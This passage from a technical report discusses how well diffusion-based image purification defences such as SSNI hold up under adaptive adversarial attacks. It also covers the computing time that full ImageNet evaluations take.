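SSNI's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 30.0% when the attacker knew about the defence, but the test used only 20 pages, so the uncertainty range for the lower figure is 10% to 50%. In a more informative comparison on 60 pages, with an attacker unaware of the defence, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. On photos with smooth, low-frequency perturbations, SSNI's chosen noise level rose by only about 1%. This supports the suspicion that SSNI can treat an attacked image as clean, though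 these perturbations are much larger than those it was designed for.

### What a full evaluation costs

Computing time is a practical explanation for the weaker tests. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu and colleagues reported that evaluating 1,024 ImageNet images took about seven days on eight graphics cards, which is about 79 minutes per image on one card.

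Repeated purification adds to an attack's running time. Sun and colleagues needed about 41 seconds on an A100 to purify one ImageNet image with Lee and Kim's purifier and SSNI. An attack with 20 rounds and 20 runs per round needs 400 purifications. Running them one at a time through the full chain would take about four and a half hours per image, not counting backward passes. Batching and surrogates reduce this, but running time helps explain why ImageNet tests often stop at 20 rounds when CIFAR-10 tests use 200.

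Computing time is a weaker justification for using BPDA. In the July 2026 tests, an attack took 2.2 minutes per image with BPDA and 2.3 minutes with the gradient of the three-step surrogate. Newer purifiers are also becoming faster to attack. NADD purifies an ImageNet image in about a second on an H100, a newer data-centre processor, and Lin and colleagues ran Divide-and-Conquer with four network evaluations instead of 200, with almost the same accuracy on shop pages.
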